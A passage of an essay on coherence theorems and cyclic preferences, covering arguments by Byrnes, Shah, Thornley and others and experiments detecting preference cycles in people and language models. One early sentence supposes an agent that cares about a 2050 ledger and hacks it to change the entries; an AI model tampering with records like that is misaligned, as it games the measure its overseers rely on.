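Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that the theorem doesn't constrain the agent's behavior if the agent always starts in the same place and the possible paths form a tree. In a tree, paths divide but never rejoin, so two successive choices between left and right lead to four final states. There would be only three if left then right led to the same state as right then left.

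Each final state of a tree can be reached by only one path, so it contains a complete record of what the agent did. We can then make any policy optimal by counting departures from it:

v(s) = −(number of steps on the path to s at which the agent departed from the policy)

From any point in the tree, following the policy adds no further departures, and doing anything else adds at least one. The policy is therefore optimal from every point, including those the agent would reach only by mistake. We have assigned values only to final states, as the theorem requires, but each final state now represents a whole history.

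Another commenter on the post explains why merging matters with the example of a building that has two prize rooms. The agent can enter by the front door or the side door and can reach both rooms from either. If only the room matters, and the rooms are not equally good, no optimal policy chooses room A from the front door and room B from the side door. But suppose the states also record the route, and the agent gets 3 extra points for going straight ahead. Going straight leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door, so that policy is now optimal. The two doors no longer offer the same choice, because "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states. Maurice can avoid the theorem in the same way if his final states record what he refused.

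The real world may be more like a tree than it seems, because if the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of the universe in 2050 determines everything that happened before. Byrnes gives the example of someone who prefers never to use their little finger. In principle, we could restate this as a preference about the speeds of an enormous number of air molecules on 1 January 2050.

Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result. Suppose an agent cares only about what a ledger will record in 2050. It can do what it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger to change the entries. Byrnes says that if nobody could ever alter the ledger, we should not call this a preference about the future, because the ledger would just make the agent care about its history.

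### Which differences the world cares about

The theorem therefore constrains behaviour only if final states leave out most of the past, and someone has to decide what to leave out. In a comment on *a confusion about preference orderings*, Byrnes writes that having a utility function is trivial unless it applies to something like the state of the world at a certain later time. Byrnes concentrates on the future for practical reasons. People care about it and will want AI systems that can change it, and Byrnes thinks such systems are both the most impressive and the most dangerous.

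In a related argument, Yudkowsky says that a training process that grades an AI system by later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that end up back where they started. He thinks evolution has had the same effect on animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. One could invent a preference for having traded cherries for bananas, bananas for apples and apples for cherries, but a process that rewards having more fruit at the end won't produce an animal with that preference.

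This is a good reason to expect few cycles in whatever the training process measures, but a much weaker reason to expect a system to care only about outcomes. In the debate about Shah's post, one commenter imagined a pretend stock market run by high-school students who don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another commenter answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded consistently. That is plausible if some of the students care about money and the money limits what the others can do. If nobody cares about it, there is no pressure to be consistent about money.

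Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, suggested using this kind of pressure to define outcomes. Two histories would belong to the same group if and only if no optimization process in our part of the universe, such as training by a company or natural selection, is likely to distinguish between them. Suppose a robot twitches in a random sequence. No such process is likely to distinguish this sequence from another, so both histories belong to the same group. A utility function that assigns one number to each group can't rank the robot's actual twitches above the alternatives, so the policy construction fails.

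Like Gustafsson's principle, the proposal gives a way to individuate outcomes, but it doesn't ask which preferences are rational. Whether a difference between outcomes counts depends on facts about what shapes agents. For Herb's car shares, it would depend on whether the selection of investors is likely to be affected by which share he turned down. If selection depends only on returns, the two versions of Fiat count as the same outcome and his preferences are cyclic.

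But the agent may itself be an optimization process. If the robot works hard to produce exactly its own sequence of twitches, then the robot is a process that distinguishes that sequence from others, and the group splits in two. To keep the group together, we would have to ignore what the robot cares about and consider only the processes that produced the robot. Coherence would then mean consistency by the standards of the agent's makers. Ngo raised a different objection. He doesn't think coherence arguments add much once we rely on facts about which goals are likely.

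### Theorems that already assume transitivity

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of the theorems people cite in this debate implies that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing an option that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has transitivity among its axioms, so it can't be a reason to accept transitivity. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pump arguments remain, but they rest on assumptions that people can reject.

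Shah replied with a small theorem. Let p(x, y) be the amount that an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, where p(x, y) is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose no round trip costs the agent money overall. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both positive, then p(z, x) must be negative. Otherwise the trip from x to y to z and back to x would cost the agent money overall.

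This is a valid argument against cycles, but it depends on how we describe the worlds. It requires that the price of a move depend only on the agent's current world and the world it could move to, not on its past, and that the agent be able to return to x. If x is a complete history, the agent can't return to it, so the theorem excludes nothing. Thornley replied that the theorem establishes only acyclicity, while the theorems about expected utility need transitivity of weak preference. Shah acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, because it gives every pair of worlds a price.

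Completeness matters here because a missing preference can look like a violation of transitivity. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this, though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. If her lack of preference were indifference, she would violate the textbook version of transitivity, but if it is a preferential gap, she violates only completeness.

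Thornley proposes a rule that protects such a person: she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she follows it and gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, she won't later swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that the rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

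She would still fail Wentworth and Lorell's test. Suppose that, when the rule doesn't apply, she sometimes takes the album over the egg and sometimes the egg over the album, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar. Her choices are then optimal only if all three outcomes have the same value, although she would always take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. Wentworth and Lorell say that their theorem is about revealed preferences, and choices alone don't show whether she is indifferent or has a gap. Under the test, she therefore counts as not caring about the dollar, even though her rule keeps her from losing it.

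Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee protection from such losses either. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) reports that under Savage's axioms, a dominated act usually has the same expected utility as some act that dominates it. An agent with complete and transitive preferences who only maximizes expected utility could therefore choose the dominated act.

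## How cyclic preferences are detected in people and language models

The academic, Maurice and the flat hunter are characters in examples, and a philosopher tells us what they prefer. We have to infer the preferences of a real person or a language model from choices or answers, and what we should look for depends on what a preference is.

*Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann, 2023) describes Sophie, a student choosing her main subject. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. These preferences could be dispositions to choose, judgements about which subject is better, or just a convenient summary of her behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) separates the claim that people behave *as if* they had utilities and degrees of belief from the bolder claim that these are real psychological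 states that determine their choices. On the "as if" reading, Sophie has cyclic preferences if a cycle summarises her choices better than any alternative, such as a ranking with occasional mistakes.

Sandmann thinks a cycle can also be a sign of indecision. Sophie can take only one of three subjects and wants to justify her choice to herself, but whichever she considers, she prefers another. She may resolve this by lowering her standard of justification or by finding a fourth subject that she prefers to all three. She may also realise that philosophy includes courses on quantum theory, and come to prefer it to physics. In these cases she was only provisionally undecided. If none of this happens, she is solidly undecided. She is not indifferent, because if she were, she could justify choosing any of the three.

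Maurice splits staying at home into two outcomes, but Sophie still treats philosophy as one option when she thinks about it in more detail, and she changes her mind about it. Sandmann regards indecision as compatible with irrationality, so Sophie may be both undecided and irrational. But an experimenter who offered her two subjects at a time could get three firm answers and never notice that she can't decide.

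### Asking the same question twice

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single cycle of three choices is weak evidence of a cyclic preference. Experimenters therefore offer each pair many times and count the answers, treating the twentieth choice as the same as the first. If they described each outcome by its complete history, no outcome would recur, and no results could show a cycle. Every experiment on cycles therefore relies on a coarser description and assumes that participants don't care about what it leaves out.

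Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example in which this assumption fails. Jim, a student, meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Offered each pair 30 times, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational, but she always picks the place closer to where she has been teaching. She teaches next to A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays.

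| Day | Her ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

All three rankings are transitive. But if she holds each of them a third of the time, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox with days instead of voters. We can remove the apparent cycle by including the length of the walk in each outcome, which is reasonable because she cares about the walk.

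A participant's priorities may shift between trials in ways the experimenter can't see. Researchers therefore need a test that can tell a real cycle from a series of changing rankings.

### Two tests and their limits

P(A over B) is the probability that someone chooses A when offered A and B. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted a person as preferring A to B if this probability was more than one half. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires P(A over C) to be at least one half whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Jim's adviser fails this test, although her preferences are not cyclic at any given time.

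Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Anyone who always chooses according to some transitive ranking satisfies the inequality, however often the ranking changes. When the current ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Under any other ranking, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the left side is at most 1. The average over many occasions therefore can't exceed 1. For Jim's adviser, the average is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

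Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The adviser's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but their total is 1.1 (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7). Switching between rankings can't explain this, because the adviser would then choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

Someone with a fixed, transitive ranking can still violate the triangle inequality by making mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adapts an example from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. A person always ranks x above y and y above z, but picks the wrong option 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. Adding her probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z, then subtracting her probability of choosing x over z, gives 0.95 + 0.95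 − 0.75 = 1.15, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1.

The test can also miss real cycles. Suppose someone's preferences always form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, but she acts on each preference only 60% of the time. Her total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so she passes. Someone with this cycle who is equally reliable on all three pairs fails only if she acts on her preferences more than two thirds of the time.

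### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. He made five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Participants saw the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Their preferences would then form the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a.

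He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction he had predicted, and by his calculation five of the violations were statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

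The pattern was less common when the gambles were spaced differently. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together.

Describing the outcomes in more detail wouldn't remove these cycles if participants chose the way Tversky thought they did. The fourth participant told him that he went by the payoff when the difference between two gambles was small and by the probability when it was big. This is a threshold rule like Handfield's "ertnog", and it doesn't depend on which gamble one has turned down. When Tversky asked whether the rule might lead to intransitivities, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

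Regenwetter and colleagues doubt that the choices show cycles. They report that Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistics in 1985, and that correcting it leaves only one significant violation. They tested the same data against the triangle inequality. For five gambles there are 20 such inequalities, and a person satisfies all of them exactly when some mixture of rankings could produce her choice probabilities. The first participant violates six. For example, he chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone with changing rankings could easily produce numbers like these by chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly.

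The data are compatible with changing rankings, but this doesn't show that the participants' rankings changed. The fourth participant's choices are also compatible with changing rankings (p = 0.25), but the rule he described produces a cycle, and Tversky considered that rule a good description of what he did.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student again chose 20 times from every pair. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the triangle inequalities significantly, about as many as we would expect from chance at the 5% level. However, both came from the same student, one from each set of cash gambles, and both had p-values below 0.01, so chance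 is a less convincing explanation for that student.

They reanalysed 107 further data sets, each of which pooled the choices of many people, and found four significant violations of transitivity. Many of the original studies had only counted cycles, which can be very misleading. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is that she puts 0 above 2, her preferences contain one cycle of three, but if she instead puts 0 above 101, they contain a hundred such cycles, even though she has still reversed only one pair.

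Explaining choices by changing rankings is a kind of redescription, since it treats the same gamble as a different option when the participant is in a different frame of mind. Unlike the tags, it can't fit every pattern of choice, because Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a participant's frame of mind doesn't depend on which pair is on offer. Without that assumption, a frame of mind would work like a tag, and no set of choices could count as evidence of a cycle.

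### Regret and counting wins

Some theories predict cycles from people's reasons for choosing. One of these is regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an example in which three bets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities but pay them in different circumstances. Suppose someone will draw a red, green or blue ball, each with a probability of one third:

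| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| G | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| H | $10 | $20 | $0 |

According to regret theory, people compare what they win with what the other bet would have paid, and they give disproportionate weight to large differences. Suppose a difference of $20 matters four times as much as a difference of $10. Between F and G, red counts 4 for G, while green and blue each count 1 for F, so they prefer G. By the same reasoning, they prefer H to G and F to H, which gives the cycle F ≻ H ≻ G ≻ F.

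Someone else might choose whichever bet is more likely to pay more. F pays more than G on two of the three colours, G more than H on two, and H more than F on two, so this person has the reverse cycle, F ≻ G ≻ H ≻ F.

Describing the outcomes in more detail removes only the first cycle. For someone who feels regret, winning nothing when the other bet would have paid $20 is worse than winning nothing when it would have paid $10. If we count these as two outcomes, the cycle disappears, as it did for Maurice. The second person cares only about the prizes and counts wins, as the flat hunter did, so the description already includes everything that matters to them and the cycle remains.

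In 1991 Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer looked for cycles like the first in people's choices. As Regenwetter and colleagues explain, studies of this kind test whether the predicted cycle is more common than its reverse. The test assumes that random mistakes would produce both equally often, which may not be true if people make more mistakes with some pairs than with others. The person in Birnbaum's example has a transitive ranking, but if she chooses once from each pair and her mistakes are independent, she will choose x over y, y over z and z over x about 23% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25) and produce the reverse cycle only about 0.2% of the time.

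Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this explanation requires high error rates, with some estimates above 25%.

More recently, Butler and Pogrebna tested people for the second kind of cycle. They offered 100 participants gambles in 11 groups of three, designed to produce cycles in people who pick whichever gamble is more likely to beat the other. Birnbaum (2020) reports in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that some of the results appeared to violate both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum objects that neither test can properly compare transitive and intransitive models when people's preferences may vary, because a mixture of rankings with some mistakes added can violate both.

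### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate cycles from noise by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually choose faster, and make fewer mistakes, when they have a strong preference. Slow choices are therefore more likely to be errors. The researchers conclude that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit t:

P(chooses x within t seconds) ≥ P(chooses y within t seconds)

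They prove that if this holds, the person's average strength of preference must favour x or neither option. The result holds for random noise of any shape, as long as the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

The example of Jim's adviser shows why this method is better than counting choices. Suppose that each day her nearest meeting place is worth 2 to her, the next 1 and the furthest 0. On Mondays and Fridays she prefers A to B by 1, but on Wednesdays she prefers B to A by 2. She therefore chooses A more often, but her fastest choices should be for B. The condition fails, so the method doesn't classify her preferences as cyclic.

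Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The method could determine every preference involved in about 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, an average of 19% per person in the first experiment and 14% in the second were real cycles. Everyone in the first experiment had at least one, but some people in the second had none.

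One participant in the second experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But the same participant chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60% of trials. All three preferences met the condition. This reverses the pattern Tversky found, because the participant chose the better chance of winning when the gambles were close and the larger prize when they were further apart.

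The researchers go too far when they write that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such a pattern. First, the theorem is about probabilities, but the experiment provides only samples. Choosing the $450 gamble in 60% of trials means choosing it 12 times out of 20, and someone tossing a coin would choose it at least that often about a quarter of the time. Second, the result depends on the link between response speed and strength of preference. If Jim's adviser took equally long to answer every day, she would meet the condition for all three pairs, and the method would wrongly report a cycle.

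Even so, this is better evidence for cycles than choice frequencies alone. The most common pattern was to accept a series of small trade-offs but reverse them when the same changes came all at once. A finer description of the outcomes would remove the cycle if people were avoiding regret, but not if they were using a threshold rule, and we can't determine which from the response times.

### Whether anyone gets pumped

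If some people have cyclic preferences, we might expect others to exploit them. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for examples of this. They found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity together with money pumps or similar schemes, but none showed a person being continually exploited because of intransitive choices among three or more options. This is weak evidence that such exploitation can't happen, because an article may discuss exploitation without testing for it.

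Researchers have more evidence about a related pattern called preference reversal. Suppose someone chooses lottery ticket A, which will probably win a small prize, over ticket B, which might win a large one. But she would sell A for $3 and wouldn't sell B for less than $5. She then prefers A to B, B to $4, and $4 to A. A trader can sell her B for $5, give her A in exchange for B, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer.

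Arkes and colleagues found four studies in which experimenters carried out trades like these. People soon stopped losing money. In one study, the rate of preference reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions.

We could remove this cycle by counting a ticket that she chooses and a ticket that she prices as different outcomes. But if participants had valued that difference for its own sake, we would expect at least some of them to keep paying for it. Their quick learning suggests that most of the reversals were mistakes and that a money pump would soon stop working on them. However, these studies didn't test cycles like the self-torturer's, which people may be less willing to give up.

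### Language models

A language model is in one way a better subject for these experiments than a person, because it is much safer to assume that the model faces the same choice each time. If each question starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier answers and can't get bored. The hundredth trial still has a different history from the first, but the model can't take that difference into account.

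Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models with 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed a model two of these, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, requiring a single letter as the answer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and varied which description came first.

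One study took random groups of three descriptions of outcomes and estimated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would have a probability of 25%. The estimated probability fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest.

They also gave each description x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the model's answers with the formula

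P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is above one half exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y), so the formula can represent inconsistent answers but not a majority cycle. It predicted the answers of larger models more accurately, which is further evidence that their preferences come close to a ranking.

The low rate of cycles is less surprising given what the models were comparing. A random group of three might contain a kayak, $500,000 and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and almost any way of comparing these gives the same order. Tversky spaced his gambles so that a threshold rule would produce a cycle, and he found fewer cycles when he changed the spacing. A model could follow a threshold rule and still produce very few cycles in random groups of three.

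The order of the options affected some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the model had no other way to express because it had to pick one option. In support, they report that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They therefore averaged the answers over both orders, so that always picking the first option counts as an even split. This made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

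Averaging in this way imposes a requirement of indifference to position. "A car, listed first" and "a car, listed second" could be two different outcomes, and a model that cared about the difference would be choosing consistently. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably assume that position gives no reason to care. But an even split could reflect a preferential gap instead of indifference, like the one Thornley's collector has between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Raising the $3,000 to $3,100 would help to distinguish a gap from indifference.

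Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions in seven languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones. This shows that the overall ranking is stable, but it doesn't test for cycles, because two very similar rankings can still order neighbouring options differently. If a model used one ranking for some pairs and the other for the rest, its choices could form a cycle.

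More detailed descriptions might remove some of the remaining cycles. The model is given each description as an observation and asked about the state of the world it implies, so it has to infer the rest. It may infer a different world when the alternative changes, just as the guest in Sen's example draws conclusions about a house from the offer of cocaine. If so, one description stands for two outcomes. If the model instead compares the same two worlds by an inconsistent rule, more detail won't help.

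Forced choices between two letters may also miss some of what we would call a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. If preferences are the best summary of behaviour, the answers to open questions count too, and a ranking that fits the forced choices almost perfectly fits these answers much less well.

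The 23 models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far more capable and, if the trend has continued, would produce even fewer cycles on the same 500 descriptions. The trend is weaker evidence of how they would handle a series of closely spaced options, such as Tversky's gambles or the settings of the self-torturer's device, where each step looks negligible but the total change does not.
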